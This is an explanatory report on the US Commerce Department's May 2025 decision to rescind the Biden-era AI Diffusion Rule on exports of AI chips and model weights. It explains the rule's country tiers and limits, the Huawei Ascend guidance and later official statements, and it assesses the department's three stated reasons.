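# The US Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and the reasons it gave

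## The AI Diffusion Rule and its May 15, 2025 deadline

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation on exports of the chips and trained models used in advanced artificial intelligence. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department cited three predicted effects of the rule as its reasons: it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries. A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an office of Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*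 (2026).

### Export licenses and the earlier chip controls

An export license is the government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient abroad. Most American goods can be exported without one. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress authorized the president to regulate exports of sensitive items and directed him to act mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items, decides on license applications and pursues violations. Its rules make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

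Besides exports from the United States, the EAR cover shipments from one foreign country to another, transfers within a single country, and some goods that never pass through the United States. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, is covered if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. This provision matters a good deal for AI chips because Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its processors in California and buys them from a manufacturer in Taiwan.

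BIS first put controls on advanced chips in October 2022, targeting China. It had concluded that foreign militaries and intelligence services needed the chips to build advanced AI, which they would use for faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operated. In 2024 it opened an approval program for foreign data centers, then added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

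These measures all aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of particular countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), responded to concern about large numbers of chips almost anywhere. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips in one cluster. Even in a friendly country, someone can steal a model from a cluster or rent the cluster out to the wrong customer. BIS pointed to public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier controls did not cover.

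The Biden administration said the rule was meant to keep the most capable AI models, and the means to make them, away from China and other countries of concern, while letting everyone else have most of the benefit. BIS feared that such models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and would support powerful cyberattacks. It also wanted time to study each generation of models before the largest computing clusters and the most advanced model weights spread around the world. Another goal was to keep the American lead in AI, and BIS accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to do so. The rule put no new limits on using a model remotely, through an app or a programming interface. BIS expected ordinary trade in chips and models to continue "largely unimpeded" and estimated that the rule would require 800 additional submissions.

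### What the rule required for chips

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export advanced chips to any destination, unless an exception applied. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The worldwide requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance was high enough relative to their area.

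What happened next depended on the country. The rule sorted destinations into three groups without numbering them; commentators called them tiers.

- The first group was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers there could get chips without a license once they had certified, among other things, that they would not pass them on to companies outside the group or rent them out to such companies for training the most advanced models.
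- At the other end stood Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 of the latter, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For them BIS kept its existing presumption of denial, meaning that an application fails unless officials find a good reason to grant it.
- Everyone else fell in the middle. These are the second-tier countries, in the phrase that the May 2025 announcement used. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, puts their number at about 120. India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are among the examples that the Washington think tank CSIS gives in *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

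Under the rule, BIS considered the home country of a buyer's ultimate parent company as well as the buyer's own address. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, which would have counted as Chinese.

BIS limited each second-tier country to a total of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. License applications had a presumption of approval up to that total, and BIS would refuse any beyond it. The limit could rise by up to 100% for a country whose government gave Washington security assurances.

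Two exceptions mattered most in practice. Small orders, up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per calendar year, needed no license. And data center operators could apply for trusted status as "validated end users", which took their chips out of the country limit altogether, as BIS explained on its information page for the rule. This status came in two forms:

- A universal authorization was open to companies from the first group. With one approval they could build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the first group and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
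- A national authorization was open to companies from second-tier countries as well, and covered one country at a time. It came with a ceiling per company that rose from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. BIS had set these figures to keep such clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

In return, validated operators took on many duties, including meeting the strictest tier of the US government's cloud security standard, vetting their staff, reporting their chip holdings twice a year, keeping their server rooms windowless, and using no advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese suppliers. The text is less clear on whether a national authorization also required an agreement between the two governments. One passage makes this a condition, but under another the United States "may" seek such assurances first.

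The worldwide license requirement had some narrower exceptions. Chipmakers and server assemblers outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive chips for development, production or storage. Consumer graphics cards, even very fast ones, could go to most of the world without a license if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centers.

### An order of H100s, below and above the ceiling

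TPP figures mean little until converted into chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers in its fastest version. Multiplied by 8, that is about 15,832 TPP, more than three times the threshold for control. The small-order ceiling then comes to

$$\frac{26{,}900{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 1{,}699 \text{ chips.}$$

Tom's Hardware, in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, rounds this to 1,700, though strictly the 1,700th chip would go just over. The same division gives the other limits:

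| Limit | TPP | H100s, about |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Licensed exports to one second-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, with the full increase for government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated operator, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

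Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is enforcing the rule, and a Malaysian cloud company with no foreign parent orders 1,000 H100s after the compliance date. The order comes to 15,832,000 TPP, which is below the license exception's annual ceiling, so the seller needs no license. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets out the required paperwork. The buyer must certify that it has not used up its allowance for the year. The seller must notify BIS before shipping, because the shipment exceeds 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s), and submit the certificate within 30 days of the export. The chips must go directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and they do not count toward Malaysia's country limit. A second order of 1,000 in the same year would take the company past the ceiling, so the exception would not cover it.

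Now suppose the first order is for 2,000 chips, or 31,664,000 TPP. The seller has to apply for a license and attach a purchase order for the actual quantity. BIS presumes approval as long as Malaysia has room under its limit, and this order uses about 4% of that limit. A license would normally be valid for one year. If earlier buyers have filled the limit, BIS refuses the license, and the company's only remaining option is to become a validated operator with its own allowance.

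Before the AI Diffusion Rule, neither order would have needed a license, because the earlier controls did not cover ordinary sales to Malaysia. An order from Saudi Arabia would already have needed one.

### Model weights

The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. BIS reasoned that a thief who gets the weights can keep the model permanently, copy it without limit and more easily remove its safeguards. The control covered closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) that took 10²⁶ or more computational operations to train. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for capability and left room to replace it with a better measure.

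Companies from the first group could receive such weights without a license and store them in any country outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau, provided that the facility met BIS's security requirements. BIS would review license applications from all other companies under a presumption of denial. The EAR also covered weights that a foreign developer had trained on chips subject to the EAR.

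The control did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### In force in January, binding in May

Many accounts have the rule "taking effect" on May 15, 2025. It took legal effect on January 13. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, a kind of regulation that takes legal effect when issued, with public comment afterwards. The sequence in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text runs as follows:

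- **January 13, 2025:** the rule takes legal effect, and licensed exports start to count toward the country limits.
- **January 15, 2025:** the Federal Register, the government's official journal, publishes it.
- **May 15, 2025:** the compliance date for most provisions, 120 days after publication, and the last day for public comments. Shipments already on their way to port could still go out under the old terms if they arrived by June 16.
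- **January 15, 2026:** the compliance date for three sets of security requirements, on the protection of chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity and the vetting of staff.

BIS said the four-month gap was meant to give companies time to learn the rule and comment on it. Companies could immediately use the parts that helped them, such as the new license exceptions.

Sources sometimes misstate when the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in an update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, refers to requirements "that are effective on May 15, 2025". Even BIS's information page listed the rule as taking effect "upon publication", two days after it did. The date matters legally because the rule had been part of the EAR for four months by May 2025, so a decision not to enforce it could not remove it.

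### Pressure before May 2025

The campaign against the rule began before BIS had released it.

- **January 5, 2025:** Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, attacked the coming rule in a company blog post.
- **January 13:** Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, came out against it on the day of its release. Two members of the European Commission, Maroš Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen, issued a joint statement of concern.
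- **February 27:** Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on the new administration to change the treatment of second-tier countries.
- **Mid-April:** seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to withdraw the rule.
- **April 30:** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the administration to revise it. The AI developer Anthropic pressed the other way on the same day, asking the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it.

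BIS's formal comment period ran alongside all this. Federal Register (2025) records show 67 public comments by the time it closed.

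## What Commerce announced on May 13, 2025

On May 7, 2025, six days before the announcement, an unnamed spokesperson for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it "would stymie American innovation". The spokesperson said BIS would replace it with "a much simpler rule", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. Bloomberg reported the same day that the administration planned to rescind the rule but had not decided how to proceed. Asked by a reporter whether he would ease chip restrictions on Gulf countries, President Trump said, "We might be doing that, yeah."

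Two of the three later reasons, innovation and burden, are already recognizable in the May 7 statement. The spokesperson did not mention foreign relations.

### The text of the release

The formal announcement followed on Tuesday, May 13. It was a press release of about a page, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department gave its reasons in two sentences. The rule's new requirements, it wrote, would have:

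- "stifled American innovation";
- "saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements"; and
- "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries" by demoting them to "second-tier status".

All three reasons are predictions, since companies had not yet had to comply with most of the rule. The department gave no figures or examples to support them and did not name any of the dozens of countries it mentioned. It also did not discuss the concerns that had led BIS to write the rule, such as the theft of model weights or Chinese companies' use of data centers in third countries.

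The department also announced that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. This instruction did not change the text of the regulation. The department gave no end date for it and made no exception for any part of the rule, including the control on model weights. It also did not say whether exporters could keep using the rule's new license exceptions, which had been available since January.

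Kessler, who runs BIS, had been sworn in two months earlier, on March 13, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler*. In the first Trump administration he was the assistant secretary of commerce for enforcement and compliance. In the release he promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. He called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". He did not define a trusted country, which the AI Diffusion Rule had tried to do by sorting countries into three groups.

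BIS said it would make the rescission official later, through a notice in the Federal Register, and would write a new rule to take the old one's place. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the department gave neither a timeline nor any content for the replacement. The announcement also dropped the May 7 statement's description of the replacement as "simpler". Another law firm, Jenner & Block, suggested in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that BIS might drop the country tiers and license exports more strictly everywhere, or abandon a global system and aim new controls at smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia.

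### Two official versions

BIS changed the release within days of issuing it. The original is still available as a PDF dated May 12, although Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported it as a May 13 statement. The revised version, on the BIS website, is dated May 13. The two versions differ on two substantive points.

| | Original (PDF dated May 12) | Revised (web page dated May 13) |
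|---|---|---|
| The AI Diffusion Rule | The department "initiated" a rescission | The department "announced" a rescission |
| Huawei's Ascend AI chips | Using them "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls | Guidance alerts industry to "the risks" of using Chinese advanced chips, including specific Ascend models |

The first change made no legal difference, because under either verb the formal rescission was still to come. But "initiated" is more accurate, because "announced a rescission" is easier to read as a finished act. Some readers took it that way from the start. The Associated Press, in PBS News' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*, reported that the department "has rescinded" the rule. The headline of Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) also describes the rescission as complete, although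 the text below it correctly uses "initiated a rescission".

### The warning about Huawei chips

The second change concerned the first of three guidance documents BIS issued with the release. Ascend is the Chinese company Huawei's line of AI chips. American export controls can apply to Chinese chips through the direct-product provisions, which also cover Nvidia's chips from Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argues that Chinese advanced chips were probably designed with American software, or made on equipment that depends on American technology. If so, sending the design files to the factory probably required a license, and sending the finished chips back to the designer probably required another. Making the chips without those licenses probably involved a violation. General Prohibition 10, an older part of the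 EAR, forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A company that runs an Ascend chip in its data center could therefore be breaking American law, wherever the data center is.

BIS said it would presume that this applies to three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It told companies to confirm with their suppliers that the licenses existed, and warned that penalties could include imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges. It said it would not penalize anyone who obtained a chip only to analyze it, for instance by taking it apart.

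The guidance therefore rests on a series of linked probabilities. The original release stated without qualification that using the chips violates the controls, and the revised wording is closer to the guidance. BIS made the change by May 16, when Akin Gump added a note that an updated release was available.

BIS does not seem to have given a reason. It may simply have been correcting an overstatement, but the timing also fits Chinese pressure. The United States and China had just held trade talks in Geneva, and China accused Washington of undermining them, as The Japan Times reported. The Chinese response came in stages:

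- **May 15:** at a press conference, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of restricting Chinese chips on "trumped-up charges", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025).
- **May 19:** the ministry acknowledged the new wording but called the substance unchanged. It also disclosed that it had protested through the two governments' consultation channels. The Chinese state broadcaster carried the statement in CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025).
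- **May 21:** the ministry warned that anyone who carries out the American measures, or helps to, may be violating China's law against foreign sanctions. That law gives Beijing wide discretion to punish companies, Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) noted.

The ministry was right on the substance. BIS kept the guidance in place, with the list of Ascend chips and a warning to companies "in the United States and abroad". Removing "anywhere in the world" from the release did not narrow the warning's reach. A company with business in both countries now faced threats from the US government for using the chips and from the Chinese government for complying with the US guidance.

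### Guidance on Chinese AI models and on diversion

The second document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), covers American chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, typically in a rented data center elsewhere. A seller may need a license if it knows that the data center will do such training and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applies to a data center operator that transfers its chips to such a user, and to Americans who provide support. BIS added that companies may not "self-blind", meaning they cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not finding out.

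The department's release described a warning about the "training and inference" of Chinese AI models, inference being the everyday running of a finished model, but the policy statement covers only training. A Chinese company that rents American chips abroad to train an ordinary commercial model would not trigger the license requirement by that alone. However, BIS reserved the right to add foreign companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements, even if they had violated nothing.

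The third document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was meant to help sellers spot smuggling. BIS listed eleven warning signs, including a customer who never bought advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, an order too large for the private home it is going to, and a data center that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the servers. BIS also recommended checks on new customers, with extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more.

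In this guidance, BIS was already treating the AI Diffusion Rule as if it were not in effect. Its list of destinations that require a license for advanced chips includes only the country groups that the earlier controls covered, although the text of the regulations had required a license worldwide since January.

The three documents mostly explained how existing prohibitions apply, though the department presented them as steps to "strengthen" chip controls. For second-tier countries, the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips each country could receive, whatever the seller knew about the buyer. The guidance set no such limit and relied on sellers to notice that something was wrong.

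### What officials added in June and July

On June 4, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate appropriations subcommittee that under a replacement rule, allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centers and cloud services using them. Bradley Dress of the news service MLex called this the administration's "most detailed plan yet" in *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says* (2025). Lutnick said the new rule was coming soon but could not give a date, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025), which relied on Export Compliance Daily's report of the hearing.

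Lutnick also gave an example of the diplomatic reason. He told the senators that Poland's prime minister had confronted him about the country's place in the rule and asked why Poland, as part of Europe, was being treated that way. TrendForce reports that Lutnick placed Poland in the strictest tier, but it was in the middle tier, one below Germany and most of its other large EU partners.

Lutnick's condition is somewhat at odds with the complaint. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Polish cloud company could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license and applied for validated status in its own name. If Lutnick meant the condition literally, Poland would get its chips, but an American company would have to operate them.

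The following week, Tim Mooney, acting director of the BIS division that drafts regulations, told an industry advisory committee that the document formally rescinding the rule was in its second round of review by other agencies. He hoped it would be published "fairly soon". He said BIS was still discussing whether it needed new provisions "to kind of fill that void", and that the national security concerns behind the rule were "generally not going to go away". He also said the new leadership's main instruction was to make things simpler wherever possible. Export Compliance Daily reported these remarks in *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025).

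Several exporters at that meeting had a more immediate problem with delays in getting licenses they already needed. When one of them complained that BIS was not processing licenses, Mooney said that applications were moving, though some took longer than usual. A committee member answered that they had not seen a license come out since January. Later, Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said licensing had "basically ground to a halt" over six months.

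Kessler testified about his bureau's budget before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on June 12. According to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), he spent his time on enforcement, not on the three reasons for rescinding the rule or on a replacement. He asked for $303 million for fiscal year 2026, which he called the largest investment in the bureau's history. The money would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents in the United States and raise the number of export control officers abroad, who check whether foreign companies comply with the rules, from 12 to 30. The request fits the May guidance, since controls that depend on catching bad buyers need people to catch them, though 30 officers is still not many for the whole world.

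He also estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and that most would go to customers in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) quotes him warning against "a false sense of security", because China was "catching up quickly". For comparison, Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that the research firm Omdia put Nvidia's 2024 shipments to its largest customers alone at two million or more.

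At the same hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Kessler whether Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had signed security agreements to keep American technology from being diverted. The AI Diffusion Rule would have offered such countries a higher chip limit in exchange for security assurances. Because the rule was not being enforced, the administration had to obtain any assurances deal by deal.

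On July 23 Lutnick said officials were still working on the replacement. Around the end of the month, a group of senators wrote to him and Secretary of State Marco Rubio about what it should contain, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They agreed that critics had "rightfully" faulted the Biden rule as too complicated and burdensome, but asked that the new rule preserve one of its aims, keeping the "center of gravity for AI infrastructure" in the United States.

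## Whether the three reasons hold up

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody can check the Commerce Department's three predictions against results. The evidence is the rule's text, a few official estimates, and forecasts from companies and governments, most of which had a stake in the rule. Kharon, a firm that sells research on sanctions and export controls, observed that BIS had "aligned with industry criticisms" in its release. The department's reasons match the companies' arguments closely enough that those arguments are the best guide to what it meant.

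### Innovation

The department did not explain how a limit on exports would stifle innovation at home, but critics in industry offered an explanation. They argued that American companies would sell fewer chips abroad, foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, and American technology would lose its place as the world's standard. Ken Glueck of Oracle made a version of this argument in January. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS on April 15 that the controls were so complicated and far-reaching that they would harm the industry's long-term competitiveness. The seven Republican senators who wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that month predicted that countries would buy "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology, as Jenner &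 Block noted.

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* quotes two chief executives who took up this theme at a Senate hearing the week before the announcement. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD said her company was "happy" to see the rule go and asked for simple rules that would spread American technology while letting allies protect it. Sam Altman of OpenAI liked the idea of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", but said there should still be guardrails. Nvidia, in a statement, predicted new jobs and a smaller trade deficit. These are all forecasts by companies that sell chips or need many of them.

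In a comment to BIS, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tied the rule to innovation more directly. It argued that developers improve their models by collecting data on how people use them, and that only worldwide use produces enough data. But the rule put no new limits on apps and programming interfaces, which is how most people abroad use American models. It could have reduced that use only indirectly, for example if a regional chip shortage made the service slow or expensive. BIS acknowledged some of this concern in the rule, accepting that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss.

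Together, the rule's limits on second-tier countries left room for a great many chip sales. If there were about 120 such countries, their limits for 2025 to 2027 added up to roughly 95 billion TPP, or six million H100s. The limits applied to the chips installed in a country, so a chip that broke down or left the country stopped counting.

The total is misleading, however, because one country could not use another's unused share, and most of the 120 were unlikely to want anything like 50,000 H100s. The limits would have mattered mainly in the few countries where someone was planning very large data centers. Even there, a big American cloud company could have avoided them by obtaining universal validated status. If it had the equivalent of one million H100s worldwide, it could then have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's entire ordinary limit. A company a tenth of that size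 could have placed only 7,000 there on the same terms. The smaller company could have applied for a national authorization instead, but the percentages favored the largest operators.

Critics had a stronger argument about how the limits would work over time. BIS set them in TPP, so as chips got faster, the same limit would have covered fewer of them. It also set no figures for the years after 2027 and promised only to review the limits annually. A government planning data centers a decade ahead might reasonably prefer a supplier with worse chips if that supplier's government did not set the buyer's quota every year.

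Under Secretary Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Even if Huawei had exported every one and each had matched an H100, they would have equaled the limits of just four second-tier countries. A buyer turned away by Nvidia in 2025 would therefore have struggled to find a Chinese substitute in any quantity. BIS also warned that using Ascend chips could violate American law. But Kessler said that China was catching up quickly, so the senators' fear looks more plausible for 2027 than for 2025.

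Under the rule, American companies would probably have lost some large sales in a few countries, and perhaps some market share later. The department's broader claim, that the rule would have stifled innovation, is mostly assumption. Lost revenue can mean less research, but the rule did not limit how many chips an American company could buy and install in the United States.

### Burden

In its own published estimate, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to add 800 submissions, which it thought would fit within the paperwork totals the government had already approved. It allowed 29.6 minutes for a license application and 1.5 hours for a filing under a license exception, so the 800 submissions would take between about 395 hours, if all were applications, and 1,200 hours, if all were exception filings. That is less than one person's working year for the whole industry.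 BIS handles something like 40,000 license applications in a normal year, so 800 more would add about 2% to the caseload of a bureau with several hundred staff.

These numbers are hard to believe. BIS noted alongside them that companies rarely have to submit anything to use a license exception, but the rule's new exception for small orders required the seller to send BIS a certificate after exporting. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders in that category. Unless buyers worldwide place only a few hundred such orders a year, the certificates alone would have exceeded the estimate.

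The estimate also covered only the time spent on forms and records. Much of the work lay elsewhere, and some of it fell on companies that needed no license at all:

| Company | New duty |
|---|---|
| Seller to a buyer in the first group | Obtain a one-time certificate from the buyer and send a written notice with every shipment. File the certificate with BIS if the buyer's total reaches 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s |
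| Chipmaker or server assembler using the manufacturing exception | Account for the controlled chips entering and leaving each facility, with records updated at least every six months |
| Cloud company training a top closed model for a customer whose parent is outside the first group | Ask whether the customer means to export the model, and if so apply for a license or tell the customer to |
| Universal validated operator | Notify BIS 180 days before any chips go to a new data center |

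Sales to the 18 allies were therefore not quite as free as the White House suggested when it wrote that "no restrictions apply" to them. For validated operators, the security requirements probably cost the most. BIS did not analyze the effects on small businesses. The law did not require it to, because BIS had issued the rule without first proposing it.

The rule exempted small orders from licensing, which its defenders could cite in its favor. A university buying 200 H100s would have needed to fill in a certificate but not wait for permission. But the White House was counting orders, while chipmakers care about the number of chips. If buyers placed 99 orders of 100 chips each and one of 50,000, the exception would cover 99% of the orders and about 17% of the chips. The exception also weakened security. Anthropic, which wanted BIS to keep the rule, asked it to lower the ceiling on license-free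 orders to make smuggling harder, a change that would have meant more paperwork.

Delays may have been a bigger worry than paperwork. Exporters were already complaining of stuck licenses in June 2025, even though BIS was not enforcing the rule. Those delays suggest that a new worldwide license requirement could have imposed costs that a count of paperwork hours leaves out, though they are not evidence of what the rule itself would have cost.

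Companies still had to check their customers after enforcement ended. Kharon counted seven due-diligence steps in BIS's guidance on diversion, and advised companies to screen for hidden Chinese ownership. Under the guidance, a seller has to determine, for example, whether a customer in Singapore is a front for someone in Shenzhen, which is harder than calculating whether an order exceeds a TPP limit.

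This reason has the best support of the three. The rule imposed many duties, BIS almost certainly underestimated them, and even senators who wanted to keep parts of the rule agreed that it was too burdensome. The evidence does not show how large the burden would have been, or whether the security gained would have justified it.

### Relations with partners

"Dozens of countries" understated the number facing limits. Digital Policy Alert counted about 120. Subtracting the first group and the 22 arms-embargoed countries from the 193 UN members leaves about 150. The countries outside the first group included Switzerland, India, Israel and 17 of the 27 EU members.

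In their joint statement of January 2025, the European commissioners Šefčovič and Virkkunen argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. Lutnick's account of the Polish prime minister's complaint shows that the limits still caused resentment in the spring. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS made its May 2025 announcement amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

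The rule would also have divided the EU's single market, in which a German company can normally ship a server to Warsaw as easily as to Hamburg. To buy chips under the exception for allies, the German company would have had to certify that it would not pass them on to any company located or headquartered outside the first group without BIS's permission. The exception also excluded buyers with headquarters or parent companies outside the first group, so a Polish company could not have used it to buy chips for a data center in Germany.

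The Biden administration answered that countries and companies could earn better terms. Dawn (2025) reported that National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan described the rule as an incentive for partners to use trusted vendors. A government could double its country's limit by giving assurances, and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a company that became a validated operator would leave more of that limit for others.

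It is uncertain how good this answer was, because hardly any country had time to try it. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given assurances was empty. BIS had also said that the first group stood out for its measures against diversion and for companies likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. Giving assurances would have raised a country's limit without moving it into that group, so Poland could have been allowed its 100,000 H100s and still ranked below Germany.

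I suspect the ranking did more diplomatic damage than the limits.

A limit of 50,000 H100s would have hampered few countries in 2025, but every government could see which group the rule put it in, and no license exception changed that. There is good evidence that partners resented the rule, but much less that it did lasting harm. Any such harm is hard to separate from the effects of the tariffs that the Trump administration had announced on most of the same countries by May 2025. The administration also continued to treat partners differently. In November 2026, BIS imposed new license requirements on five named countries, including Brazil and Singapore.

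### What the reasons left out

All three reasons concern the rule's drawbacks. The department did not argue that the benefits BIS had expected from the rule were small or that something else would provide them. According to Dawn, Sullivan had said the rule would make it hard for competitors to use "smuggling and remote access" to evade American controls. Remote access means renting chips in another country's data center instead of importing them. Nextgov pointed out that the measures BIS announced in May 2025 did not replace parts of the old rule, including its control on model weights.

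Nvidia did dispute the benefits, writing in January that the rule "would do nothing to enhance US security" and was only presented as a measure against China, as Dawn reported. That goes too far, because limits on quantity restrict what smugglers can divert even when sellers don't notice the smuggling, and the weights control covered something that earlier rules did not. A more moderate objection is that most second-tier buyers posed no threat, so the rule restricted many harmless sales to stop a few harmful ones. The department could have made that case, but it would have needed an estimate of how many chips were reaching China through second-tier countries.

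Members of both parties objected to dropping everything. On July 31, 2025, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican member, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Export Compliance Daily reported that they asked for the replacement rule to include incentives for companies to keep in the United States most of the computing infrastructure that trains the leading models, and strong security requirements for data centers abroad. The senators wrote that companies were "eager" to move much of their infrastructure overseas because foreign governments were offering generous subsidies. They feared that the United States would cede the development of military AI to countries that did not share its interests.

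Their first request resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies with universal validated status keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Unlike their request, the requirement counted all of a company's AI computing power, not just what it used for training, and it bound only companies that sought that status.

The letter also shows a disagreement about what American innovation depends on. Nvidia and AMD see a large Gulf data center full of American chips as a success, because they think the alternative is one full of Chinese chips. Warren and Rounds saw the same data center as a part of the American lead that had moved abroad. In its first reason, the department assumed the companies were right. Kessler's figures on Huawei support the senators' view in the short run, since few buyers could have found enough Chinese chips to fill such a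 data center in 2025. Over a longer period, which view is right depends on how fast Chinese production grows.

The risks did not go away. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a regulation to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centers in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). This shows that the same bureau, under the same president, came to regard one of the AI Diffusion Rule's main concerns as serious enough to regulate, though it does not prove that the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked.

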